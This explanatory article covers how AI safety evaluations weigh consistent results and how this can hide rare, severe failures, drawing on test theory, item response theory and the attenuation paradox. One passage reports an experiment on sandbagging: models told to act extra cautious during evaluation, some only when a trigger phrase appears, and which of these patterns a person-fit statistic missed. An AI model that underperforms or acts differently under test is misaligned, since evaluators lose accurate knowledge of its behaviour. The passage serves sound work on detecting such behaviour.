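# How weighting AI evaluations by reliability can hide rare, serious failures

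## What reliability and validity mean in an AI evaluation

An AI safety evaluation tests how often, and in what circumstances, an AI model does something harmful. Evaluators give the model a set of requests or tasks, record what it does, decide which responses count as failures, and summarize the results in a figure such as "refuses 98% of harmful requests". Developers cite these figures when they release a model. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out that regulators increasingly use them too, citing the EU's AI Act and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

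AI evaluators borrowed the terms "reliability" and "validity" from test theory, the branch of psychology that developed around exams and personality questionnaires. A reliable test gives the same result when repeated, and a valid test measures what its users think it measures. Evaluators also borrowed the habit of trusting the consistent parts of a test more than the inconsistent ones, which they sometimes discard. This makes sense if inconsistency is a sign of a bad test, but less sense if the model itself is inconsistent and only occasionally dangerous.

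### How a safety score comes about

An item is one test prompt or scenario, such as a request for a phishing email or a simulated office in which an AI agent could delete a database. A run is one response to an item or, for an agent, the whole sequence of actions. The same item can have many different runs because language models choose their words partly at random. A judge then decides whether each run was a failure. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for phrases like "I cannot", a classifier or another language model. An aggregation rule turns the verdicts into one figure or decision. Evaluations in Inspect, the testing software of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), have much the same structure, with a dataset of prompts, a "solver" that produces the answers and a scorer.

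Many evaluators run each item only once per model. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They collected one answer per model and item, and scored it with the judge specified by the benchmark's creators.

When each item is run several times, Inspect first combines the runs of each item and then combines the items, according to UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations*. It averages the runs by default, but evaluators can choose another rule. If a model behaves safely on two runs out of three, the mean is 0.67. The median is 1, as a worked example in the software vendor Axiom's documentation shows, so it hides the failed run. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* includes an example with "pass at 5" as the headline figure, which requires only one good run in five. That is reasonable for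 attempts at a hard programming problem, but it would be a strange way to score refusals of bomb-making requests.

The choice of scorer matters at least as much. Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated five safety benchmarks into prompts and scorers and tested every pairing on 13 open models. The scorer from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, rated 97% of the answers to that benchmark's prompts unsafe. The other four scorers rated about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers unsafe.

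### Reliability

The usual definition of reliability comes from classical test theory, which Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook, carry over to AI. Test a model on some occasion and write its observed score as

X = T + E

T, the true score, is the average that the model would get over endless repetitions of the test. E, the error, is whatever is left over on this particular occasion. The theory assumes that errors average out to zero, that they do not correlate with the true scores, and that they do not correlate from one occasion to the next. It follows that the variance of the observed scores is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the share that the true scores contribute:

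reliability = var(T) / var(X) = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

Suppose the true refusal rates of a group of models have a variance of 16 (a standard deviation of four percentage points), and each model's score varies across repeated tests with a variance of 4. Then reliability is 16/(16 + 4), or 0.8. In *Correcting Fallacies in Validity, Reliability, and Classification*, the psychometrician Sijtsma (2009) asks, "What would I find when I could do it all over again?"

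The word "true" is misleading because T is only a long-run average, which includes any mistake that the test repeats every time. Truong and Koyejo give the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but wrong.

The ratio also depends on which models take the test. If the test from the example above is given to a group of very similar models, whose true scores have a variance of 1, reliability drops from 0.8 to 0.2 even though the test hasn't changed. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reports a similar effect with an AI judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 180 short answers against checklists, and a standard reliability coefficient for its verdicts was 0.5223. For error-free verdicts on the same answers, the coefficient was 0.5231. In simulations that kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only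 how much the answers differed from one another, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. The 0.52 therefore reflected how much the answers differed rather than how accurately the judge graded them. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer labels nearly everything unsafe, so it would probably give the same verdicts if run again, but its ratio could still be low because the numerator depends on differences between models and its scores show almost none.

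Reliability estimates also depend on what the evaluator repeats. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, distinguishes variance due to prompts, models and runs. According to the tutorial, agreement between runs with one prompt and one model supports conclusions only about that prompt and model.

Work on AI agents often uses "reliability" in another sense. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes NIST's definition, taken from an international standard, as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure". Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) work in this engineering tradition in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They call an agent reliable if it behaves consistently, copes with disturbances, fails predictably and does only limited harm when it fails. Reliability weighting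 instead concerns the reliability of the test, which can be high even when the agent's is low. For example, if an agent deletes the database on every run, a test that catches it every time is highly reliable.

### Validity

Validity is how well a score reflects what evaluators want to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, links lower reliability to random error, which changes with each repetition, and lower validity to systematic error, which stays the same.

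Truong and Koyejo give a deliberately silly example of a consistent measure of the wrong thing: a benchmark made of a thousand copies of the same easy question. Every item gives the same result, so the benchmark has very high internal consistency. But if the question is a blunt request for bomb-making instructions, users who want to know whether a model is safe learn only whether it refuses that one request.

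*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, describes how a benchmark can reproduce its score while systematically covering too little of what it targets. Reliability is therefore not enough for validity. Some reliability is necessary, since a score that is pure noise cannot track anything, but more is not always better. Psychometricians use the term "attenuation paradox" for cases in which a more reliable test is less valid.

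### Giving consistent results more weight

Reliability weighting means giving items or behaviours more influence the more consistently they measure. The bluntest version is to remove items. Truong and Koyejo recommend looking for items whose results conflict with the rest of the test, since these often have a wrong answer key or ambiguous wording. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed every item on which all their models got the same result, because such an item contains no information about differences between the models. Removing these and the unanswered items reduced the suite from 5,255 items to 5,067. An item that every model passes is as consistent as an item can be, but it is removed because it adds nothing to var(T). With one run per model, though, a pass by every model means only that no model happened to fail on that run.

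A gentler approach keeps all the items and varies their weights. Evaluators can weight items by discrimination, which is how sharply an item separates models that are high on a trait from models that are low on it. They usually estimate discrimination with item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. Alternatively, they can weight each result by the inverse of its variance, so a result with twice the standard deviation of another gets a quarter of the weight.

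Other rules count a result only if it meets a threshold. For example, OpenAI's safety bug bounty covers cases where an attacker's text hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, but the behaviour "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time". An attack that works one time in five does not qualify, even though an attacker who tried it on five users would succeed about once on average. The rule governs which reports OpenAI accepts from outsiders and is not evidence of how the company grades its own models.

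Requiring judges to agree can also keep a failure out of the results. For subjective scoring, Truong and Koyejo advise using three independent judges and a majority vote, which they expect to be substantially more reliable than a single judge. If one judge sees a failure and the other two do not, the answer counts as safe.

### Why a failure can look inconsistent

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, twenty times each. One request, for a passage from a copyrighted work, drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. The twenty tries used four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the choice of words is), with five random seeds at each, and a language model sorted the answers into categories. The mixed results could therefore have at least three explanations: the temperature, the random seed, or mistakes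 in the sorting.

The model may have some chance of complying on every run. The failure probability is the chance that a given model fails a given item on a single run. A hidden failure is one whose probability is so low that a few runs will usually miss it and many are needed to reveal it. Larsen found a good deal of variation that looks like chance. With the temperature fixed at 1.0, between 13% and 24% of requests, depending on the model, changed category across the five seeds. These percentages somewhat overstate the danger because they include changes from refusal to partial answer. The models also had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to the largest ones. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes its most probable next word, 5% to 12% of requests changed category. Larsen attributes this to tiny numerical differences in the hardware's arithmetic and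 to the judge.

Alternatively, the model might comply at high temperature and never at low temperature. Chance would then play little part, and the failure would be context-dependent, meaning frequent in one kind of situation and absent elsewhere. Besides temperature, the situation can include the wording of a request, the tools available to an agent and the rest of the conversation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues deliberately created this kind of dependence with instructions that told models to behave with maximum caution only when a trigger phrase appeared. Such a model would seem erratic if its results were averaged over all the prompts, but sorting the prompts by whether they contained the phrase would reveal the pattern.

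Sijtsma compares a test to his bathroom scale, which he wants to show the same weight when he steps on it several times in a row. Learning that today's readings correlate at only 0.8 with readings from six months ago does not help him, because body weight changes. Similarly, if a model fails in one setting and not in another, low agreement between the settings may reflect the model's behavior rather than a defect in the test. The Princeton researchers add that consistent failures matter in practice, because developers can make a targeted fix when an agent always fails the same identifiable tasks, but not when the failed tasks change on each run.

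The other possibility is that the model did much the same thing all twenty times and the grading changed. Larsen could attribute at least 9 of one model's 81 changes of category at temperature zero to the judge alone. Other studies find far larger effects. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), rewording the instructions given to a single judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed the share of answers it classified as harmful by as much as 24 percentage points. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that swapping the scorer typically changed a model's unsafe rate more than swapping the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099). This held for only 8 of their 13 models, and they call the result suggestive.

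Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated how much different sources of error contribute to an evaluation's average score. He took 141 answers from four leading models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and had three judge models grade them repeatedly under different instructions. Differences involving the judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score. Grades for individual answers varied considerably when the same judge graded the same answer again, but this variation contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average because it mostly cancels out over many answers. Chance can still matter in safety testing. Messing had only one answer per model and prompt, so his figures leave out how often a model would have answered differently on a second try. The small effect of repeated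 grading on the average also doesn't mean that the grade for any single answer is reliable.

The three explanations can all lower the same reliability coefficient, but they have different consequences. A chance failure will occur in use roughly in proportion to how often people make the request. A context-dependent failure will affect nearly everyone in that context and nobody outside it. A grading mistake may mean the model didn't fail. Evaluators can begin to separate the three by rerunning an item under fixed conditions, changing one condition at a time, and giving the same transcript to several judges. They can't do any of these checks with a benchmark that stores only one verdict per item.

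### The worry, and three positions on it

Severity is how much harm a failure would do in use. Rabanser and colleagues, for instance, sort an agent's violations into low, medium and high severity and weight them 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The formula for reliability doesn't include severity, so the variances are the same whether the failure is a badly formatted date or a deleted database.

This gap matters because many of the failures most important for safety are rare, occur only in certain situations, or depend on chance. An evaluation will sometimes catch such a failure and sometimes miss it, so the items that reveal it look like bad items. An evaluator who removes or down-weights these items in good faith may get a steadier score but miss the most harmful failures. Published work supports parts of this argument, but no published experiment appears to test all of it. Such an experiment would take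 models with known failures that are both rare and severe, apply reliability weighting to the results, and count how many of the failures no longer show up.

Evaluators can favour what they can measure consistently, keep what matters even when they measure it badly, or estimate the probability of each failure directly.

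## The case for favouring tests that measure consistently

People use evaluation scores to decide which model to release, which training method to keep and whether a safety fix worked. If a score moves by several points when the model has not changed, some of those decisions will be wrong. This is the main reason to favour tests that measure consistently.

### Noisy scores and what they cost

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary by chance. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems with automated tests to check an AI agent's fixes. They combined three open models with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps) and two temperature settings, then ran each of the twelve combinations on the whole benchmark ten times, for 60,000 runs in total. The gap between a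 combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved 28.8% of the problems on its worst attempt and 32.4% on its best. Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier. Most papers give the score from a single attempt, so a reported gain of two or three percentage points may be due to chance.

Luck matters even more on a leaderboard, because the top agent tends to have been lucky as well as good. Suppose ten equally good agents each take the test once, and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is within the range Bjarnason and colleagues found. On average, the winner will score about 2.3 points above its true level.

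Averaging ten attempts would shrink that standard deviation from 1.5 points to about 0.5, but it would cost ten times as much. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000 with a single attempt per agent, according to Ndzomga's *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of one pass over a related software benchmark at more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three recent models. Models are getting cheaper to run, but *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the overall cost of benchmarking is rising. Evaluators who can afford only a limited number of runs have good reason to use them on the most informative items.

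Ndzomga proposes testing new agents only on tasks that were solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks and still ranks agents in nearly the same order as the full benchmarks. Absolute scores are harder to recover. When Ndzomga used short tests to predict the full scores of agents with unfamiliar scaffolds, the best method explained 65% of the variance, compared with 90% in the easiest setting. That is good enough for choosing between two agents, but less so for setting a safety threshold, since a claim like "fails on fewer than 1% of requests" is about the absolute score. Selecting tasks by difficulty also requires enough tasks in the middle range. One of the benchmarks, SciCode, had only four, so Ndzomga left it out of the main results. A safety benchmark on which nearly every model refuses nearly every request would also have too few.

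### Filtering by signal and noise

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) studies a common decision in model development. A developer has several candidate training datasets and can't afford to train a large model on each, so it trains small models instead and picks the dataset that produced the best small model. The paper measures how often this works using decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs for which the small models rank in the same order as the large ones.

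They wanted to know which benchmarks are good guides to such decisions, and defined two quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, across a group of similar-sized models

noise = standard deviation / mean, across the last few checkpoints of one model

Suppose a group of small models score between 30% and 40% on a benchmark, with a mean of 35%. The signal is 10/35, or 0.29. If a typical model's scores across checkpoints (copies saved during training) have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the noise is 0.7/35, or 0.02, and the signal-to-noise ratio is about 14. With a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the ratio is only about 3.

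Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise correlated strongly with decision accuracy (0.79), while neither signal nor noise alone did. So a useful benchmark must separate the models as well as measure consistently.

The researchers then ranked the subtasks of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, by their signal-to-noise ratios. The best 16 subjects together had a higher ratio than the full exam, and using only these raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. On AutoBencher, a benchmark that a language model wrote, using only the best six subtasks raised it by 5 points.

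One possible reason is that the noisy subjects contain many errors. An earlier project had found 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contained errors, and 10 of these were among the 20 subjects with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios. About seven would be there by chance, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Heineman and colleagues also reduced noise without removing anything. Averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints raised decision accuracy on the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%. On a set of short programming problems, replacing pass or fail with the probability the model assigned to the correct answer raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 2.0 to 41.8.

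The researchers' own institute, the Allen Institute for AI, used the method to choose benchmarks for developing its open language model Olmo 3. It dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to swing between favouring "yes" and favouring "no". For some other benchmarks, it replaced samples of 1,000 questions with the full set. It kept CruxEval, which tests whether a model can work out what a piece of code will do, because the developers considered this a relevant ability that no other benchmark covered. But they took it out of the coding average because it would have made the average too noisy. An evaluator could likewise leave an erratic safety test out of the headline figure and report its result alongside.

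Heineman and colleagues use "noise" to mean variation between checkpoints of the same training run, and they limit their conclusions to using small models to predict how large ones will perform. They did not study variation between repeated runs of a finished model, which is the kind that can conceal an occasional safety failure.

### The two-parameter model and Fisher information

Item response theory applies similar reasoning to single items. Its two-parameter model gives the probability that an AI model passes an item:

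P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here θ is the AI model's position on some trait, such as a tendency to respond safely, and b is the item's difficulty on the same scale. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When θ equals b, the model has a 0.5 probability of passing the item. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply that probability rises with θ around b.

On an item with b = 1 and a = 2, a model at θ = 0 passes 12% of the time, a model at θ = 1 passes 50% and a model at θ = 2 passes 88%. If a is 0.5, the figures are 38%, 50% and 62%. A pass is therefore good evidence that the model is high on the trait when a is 2, but weak evidence when a is 0.5.

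Evaluators first estimate a and b for every item from the results of many earlier models. To score a new model, they keep those values fixed and look for the θ that makes its results most likely. Leaving aside a term that pulls extreme estimates towards the average, this is the θ at which

Σ a(x − P) = 0

where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the sum runs over all the items. Each term is the gap between what the model did and what the formula predicted, multiplied by the item's discrimination. With equal gaps, the item with a = 2 therefore counts four times as much as the item with a = 0.5. This is reliability weighting written into the scoring rule.

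Fisher information measures how much one result narrows down θ. It depends on how fast the probability of passing changes as θ changes, which is aP(1 − P), and on how much a pass-or-fail result varies by chance, which is P(1 − P). Squaring the first and dividing by the second gives

I = [aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P)

An item is most informative when the model has an even chance of passing it, and its information is then I = a²/4. That is 1 for the item with a = 2 and 0.0625 for the item with a = 0.5. The standard error of θ is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information, so 16 items with a = 2 give a standard error of 0.25, and an evaluator would need 256 items with a = 0.5 to match it. By this measure, an item that a model passes almost every time provides little information, however bad the rare failure would be.

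### Choosing items one at a time

Because information depends on θ, the best items for a weak model differ from the best items for a strong one. Computerized adaptive testing, which exam boards use with students, chooses items to suit the model being tested. The evaluator starts with a guess at θ, gives the model the item with the most information at that value, updates the estimate, and repeats. A pass usually leads to a harder item and a failure to an easier one. The test ends after a fixed number of items or when the standard error is small enough.

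In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tried this on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated the item parameters from the results of 102 models and then tested checkpoints of six others. To check validity, they predicted each model's rank on one benchmark from its result on another meant to measure the same ability. The predictions were off by an average of 20.0 places with ten random items and ordinary accuracy, but by only 10.1 with ten adaptively chosen items and θ as the score. The adaptive scores also fluctuated much less from one checkpoint to the next, so in this setting greater consistency and greater validity went together.

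The method also avoided mislabelled questions. Random samples of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 of them on average, while adaptive tests of the same length contained 0.01. If the answer key is wrong, strong models that know the right answer fail the question, so it separates strong from weak models poorly. Its discrimination is therefore low, and because the formula squares discrimination, the question is even less likely to be selected.

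Odd results are harder to interpret on safety tests than on MMLU. MMLU questions have right answers, so an odd result often means the question is faulty, but on a safety test it may come from the model. The check on validity is also harder to apply, because safety benchmarks cover different kinds of harm and there is less reason to expect one to predict another.

### Applying the method to safety benchmarks

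Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model separately to each of their eight benchmarks, which gave every model eight values of θ. They then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying traits that would explain why the scores correlate. Three traits explained 77% of the variance between models, compared with 47% for a single trait. They named the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but note that these names are summaries, not established constructs.

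This analysis exposed a problem with averaging benchmarks that reward opposing behaviours. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward models for refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards them for answering requests that only look harmful. Models that do well on the first two tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77), so the scores partly cancel out in a plain average of the three. Twenty-five adaptively chosen items reproduced the ranking from that average with a correlation of 0.79. When the researchers reversed the sign of OR-Bench-Hard, so that all three measured strictness, the correlation rose to 0.96. Checking for consistency can therefore help with validity by revealing that a single score combines negatively correlated measures.

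About ten adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, which cut the cost of running each by 97% to 99%. The resulting rankings correlated with the full ones at 0.92 to 0.94. Much of the saving comes from redundancy in the benchmarks, and only part of it from adaptive selection. With ten items, adaptive selection reduced errors by only 18% to 34% compared with random selection, and with 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

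In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on six safety benchmarks. They looked for the smallest adaptive test whose ranking correlated with the full benchmark's at 0.90 or more, and compared it with a random selection of the same size.

| Benchmark | Items in full | Items in adaptive test | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random |
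|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 (target not reached) | 0.82 | 0.97 |

In the most striking result, six AIR-Bench prompts are enough to put models in roughly the right order, even though the benchmark has 314 categories of risk and six prompts can cover only a few of them. This works because models that are safer in one category tend to be safer in others. But a ranking based on six prompts can't show whether a particular model has a problem in a category those prompts don't cover.

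Spagliardi and colleagues also found that θ separates models with almost identical safety scores. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 0.95, but their θ estimates ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Some of this spread comes from the change of scale. On 1,000 items, a score of 0.957 means 43 unsafe answers and a score of 0.999 means one, a large difference that looks small in percentages. Spreading out the safest models is still useful, because developers are often choosing between them.

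For safety, the best argument for short tests is probably that developers can run them often. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest using them throughout development, for instance after fine-tuning or a change to the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). If a change makes a model broadly less safe, a ten-item test that day is more useful than a full suite several weeks later. Short tests could also free resources for evaluators to test kinds of harm they currently don't test.

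### Limits of the short tests

The two-parameter model accepts only passes and failures. Where judges had graded answers by severity, Spagliardi and colleagues counted the safest grade as a pass and everything else as a failure. A slightly careless answer and a complete set of weapons instructions both count as failures. The researchers list this loss of information as a limitation and suggest models that accept graded answers, so the limitation applies to this version of the method, not to item response theory in general.

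The item parameters also depend on which models the evaluator used to estimate them. Spagliardi and colleagues warn against treating difficulty and discrimination as fixed properties of an item. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the estimates regularly, because a new model may outperform all the old ones, and the old results then can't be used to distinguish between the items it finds hard. A new model could also have an unfamiliar kind of safety failure, and the old results would give the evaluator no reason to select the items that reveal the failure.

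Estimates of discrimination can be noisy. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and estimated the discrimination of the same items in the other. On AdvBench, the items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. A statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%.

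Estimates of item discrimination can be noisy, so evaluators should be cautious about using them as weights. Simpler methods sometimes do better. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compared a one-parameter model, which treats all items as equally discriminating, with richer models that estimate discrimination. With data from only nine AI models, the richer models were worse at predicting unseen results in three of four categories. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), items chosen with the two-parameter model reproduced rankings on a multilingual version of MMLU less accurately than items chosen with the one-parameter model, although both did well on a set of maths problems.

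Finally, a short test can at best reproduce the full benchmark, so if the benchmark misses a dangerous behaviour, even a perfect ten-item copy will miss it too. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that matching a benchmark's scores with fewer items is no evidence that those scores predict how safely a model behaves in use. They add that items that work well for today's models may give evaluators little information about later ones.

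### Person-fit statistics

The same formulas can also flag results that don't fit. Psychometricians use person-fit statistics to find test-takers whose pattern of answers is unlikely given their overall level, such as a student who fails easy questions and passes hard ones. *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* lists guessing, cheating and an unusual approach to the questions among the possible causes.

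A common version, l_z, starts with the log-likelihood of the results:

l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

To calculate l_z, the evaluator subtracts the value of l predicted by the two-parameter model from the observed value, then divides by the standard deviation of l. A large negative l_z means the pattern is surprising.

Suppose a safety test has ten easy items, each of which a model should pass with probability 0.95, and ten hard ones, each with probability 0.25. One model passes all the easy items and two hard ones. Another passes seven easy items and five hard ones. Both pass 12 of the 20 items, but l_z is about +0.8 for the first and −4.0 for the second. An evaluator would do well to start with the transcripts of the second model's three failures on easy items.

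Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested l_z on models they had instructed to be extra cautious during an evaluation, a form of sandbagging (deliberately misrepresenting one's abilities or behaviour on a test). They set the cutoff so that it would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. At that cutoff, l_z flagged 90% of cases in which the model was extra cautious only in its weakest category of harm, and 97% of cases in which a trigger phrase switched the caution on. It flagged only 35% of cases in which the model was cautious throughout, because such a model looks much like an ordinary one that is safer. Comparing θ with the model's earlier results caught most of these.

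This is encouraging for failures that form a pattern, but the researchers did not test whether l_z can find a single rare one. The formula counts unlikely failures heavily. If a model has a 99% chance of passing an item, a pass adds −0.01 to l and a failure adds −4.6. On a long test, though, the other items dilute the effect. With 196 items that the model should pass 95% of the time, the standard deviation of l is about 9, so a failure that adds −4.6 lowers l_z by only about 0.5, compared with a cutoff of −0.87 in the sandbagging experiment. Evaluators looking for isolated failures would do better to examine each item's term than to rely on the total.

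Braeken and van Laar (2025) point out in *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion* that evaluators usually estimate what is normal from data that include abnormal test-takers, which makes them harder to detect. If many of the models used for calibration share the same odd failure, that failure will look normal. When l_z flags a model, the number alone does not show whether the cause is a dangerous behaviour, a judge's mistake or a badly written item.

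## The attenuation paradox: when a more reliable test measures worse

Evaluators who favour consistent tests can point to a result more than a century old. Errors of measurement weaken correlations, so a noisy test looks less closely related to other things than it really is. Psychometricians call this attenuation. Charles Spearman described it in 1904, according to *The Reliability Problem*, a teaching guide. In modern notation,

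observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Suppose X is a safety test and Y is a record of how much harm each model does in use. Without measurement error, the two would correlate at 0.6. If the record has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be only 0.19 when the test's reliability is 0.2, and 0.38 when it is 0.8. Unreliable measures also shrink the measured differences between groups, as Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025) point out in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, although some earlier studies had denied this.

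The formula also limits validity. No test can correlate with an outcome more strongly than the square root of its own reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.64 can't have a correlation above 0.8 with any outcome.

If the true correlation stays fixed, as the formula assumes, more reliability can only help. That assumption is reasonable when evaluators raise reliability by running the same items more often, because the true score (the average over endless repetitions) stays the same. If they raise it by choosing different items, the true score changes and may move further from what they wanted to measure.

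### Tucker's hundred equal items

In 1945 the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen wrote that a test is most reliable when its items correlate highly with one another and are equally hard, with about half of the test-takers passing each. He also saw that, taken to the extreme, this produces a test on which half the people score zero and the other half get everything right. George Engelhard recounts this in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Rasch Measurement Transactions, 1993). Jane Loevinger named the paradox in 1954, calling reliability "paradoxical" because validity does not always rise with it.

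Tucker (1946) worked out the mathematics in *Maximum validity of a test with equivalent items*. Suppose a trait has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each of 100 items has its own hidden variable, which correlates r with the trait and otherwise varies by chance, independently of the other items. A person passes an item if its hidden variable is above zero, so half of the test-takers pass each item. The score is the number of items passed.

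Lord (1952), in *A Theory of Test Scores*, gives general formulas that cover this case. The correlation between passing an item and the trait is

√(2/π) × r ≈ 0.798r

It falls short of r because a pass does not show how far above zero the hidden variable was. The correlation between two items is

ρ = (2/π) arcsin(r²)

and for 100 items these give

reliability = 100ρ / (1 + 99ρ)

validity = 10 × 0.798r / √(1 + 99ρ)

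where validity is the ordinary correlation between score and trait.

| r | Correlation between items | Reliability | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.859 | 0.926 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.950 | 0.970 |
| 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.968 | 0.973 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.988 | 0.954 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.993 | 0.923 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.798 |

Reliability rises all the way down the table, but validity peaks when r is about 0.6 and then falls. This matches Tucker's finding that a 100-item test is most valid when the correlations between its items are below 0.3.

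At r = 1, chance plays no part, so everyone above average passes all 100 items and scores 100, while everyone below average fails them all and scores 0. A person half a standard deviation above average gets the same score as a person two standard deviations above. At r = 0.5, the same two people would average about 61 and 88, because the element of chance in each item spreads people out along the scale.

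Validity in this example is the product of the square root of reliability and the correlation between the true score and the trait. At r = 0.5 these factors are 0.975 and 0.995. At r = 0.8 they are 0.994 and 0.960, and at r = 1 they are 1 and 0.798. So Spearman's formula still holds. Making the items agree more closely removes error, but it also makes the true score a worse guide to the trait, and eventually the second effect is larger.

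### Lord's reply

Frederic Lord, Gulliksen's former doctoral student, thought people were making too much of the paradox. In *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"* (Lord, 1954), a reply that *Psychological Bulletin* published the following year, he first objected to the use of the ordinary correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits. As items agree more closely, the relationship between trait and score bends into an S shape, so a straight line fits worse even though the scores lie closer to the curve. Lord argued for a curvilinear correlation, which measures how closely the data follow the best-fitting curve.

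With that index, he still found a region of paradox, though a smaller one. Some paradox has to remain because at r = 1 the score only divides people into two groups. The trait predicts the score perfectly, but no curve can use the score to predict differences in the trait within each group.

Lord also thought the problem was much rarer in real tests than people supposed. At r = 0.707, every score from 0 to 100 is equally common in Tucker's example, and at higher values of r the scores pile up at both ends. Lord had noted in 1952 that real items seldom follow ability so closely. Between r = 0.5 and r = 0.7, validity changes by only about 0.005, which hardly matters in practice.

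Real items also differ from one another more than Tucker's do. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026), an analysis of 889 datasets, found that longer tests are more reliable, but by only about half as much as the textbook formula for adding equal items predicts. Added items bring new content. The analysis compares different tests rather than the same test before and after lengthening, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens when a developer adds items.

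Lord's last objection was to judging a test by a single validity coefficient, since any such figure averages over people whom the test measures well and people whom it measures badly. He preferred to ask how well a test discriminates at the level where someone has to make a decision. His index is

D = (rise in expected score per unit of trait) / (standard deviation of scores at that level of the trait)

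Lord found that, for equal items, 1/D is the standard error of the best estimate of a person's trait. D² is therefore the Fisher information that evaluators use to choose items for adaptive tests.

Raising r from 0.5 to 0.8 makes Tucker's test more reliable and cuts the standard error for an average person from 0.22 to 0.09, but it raises the standard error for a person two standard deviations above average from 0.28 to 0.41. To choose one scholarship winner from 100 candidates, Lord advises using items that the two best candidates would each pass about half the time, no matter how few of the others could pass them.

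### Other responses

Engelhard's *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* (1993) describes several ways psychometricians dealt with the problem. Gulliksen left it out of his 1950 textbook. Frederick Davis denied that reliable items and efficient measurement were in conflict. Lloyd Humphreys accepted the paradox, rejected the classical theory behind it, and proposed treating test scores only as rankings. Tucker accepted his own result but advised, "It is safer for the reliabilities to be too high." In the table above, r = 0.3 and r = 0.9 give almost the same validity, so this advice depends on Lord's observation that real items are usually at the lower end of that range.

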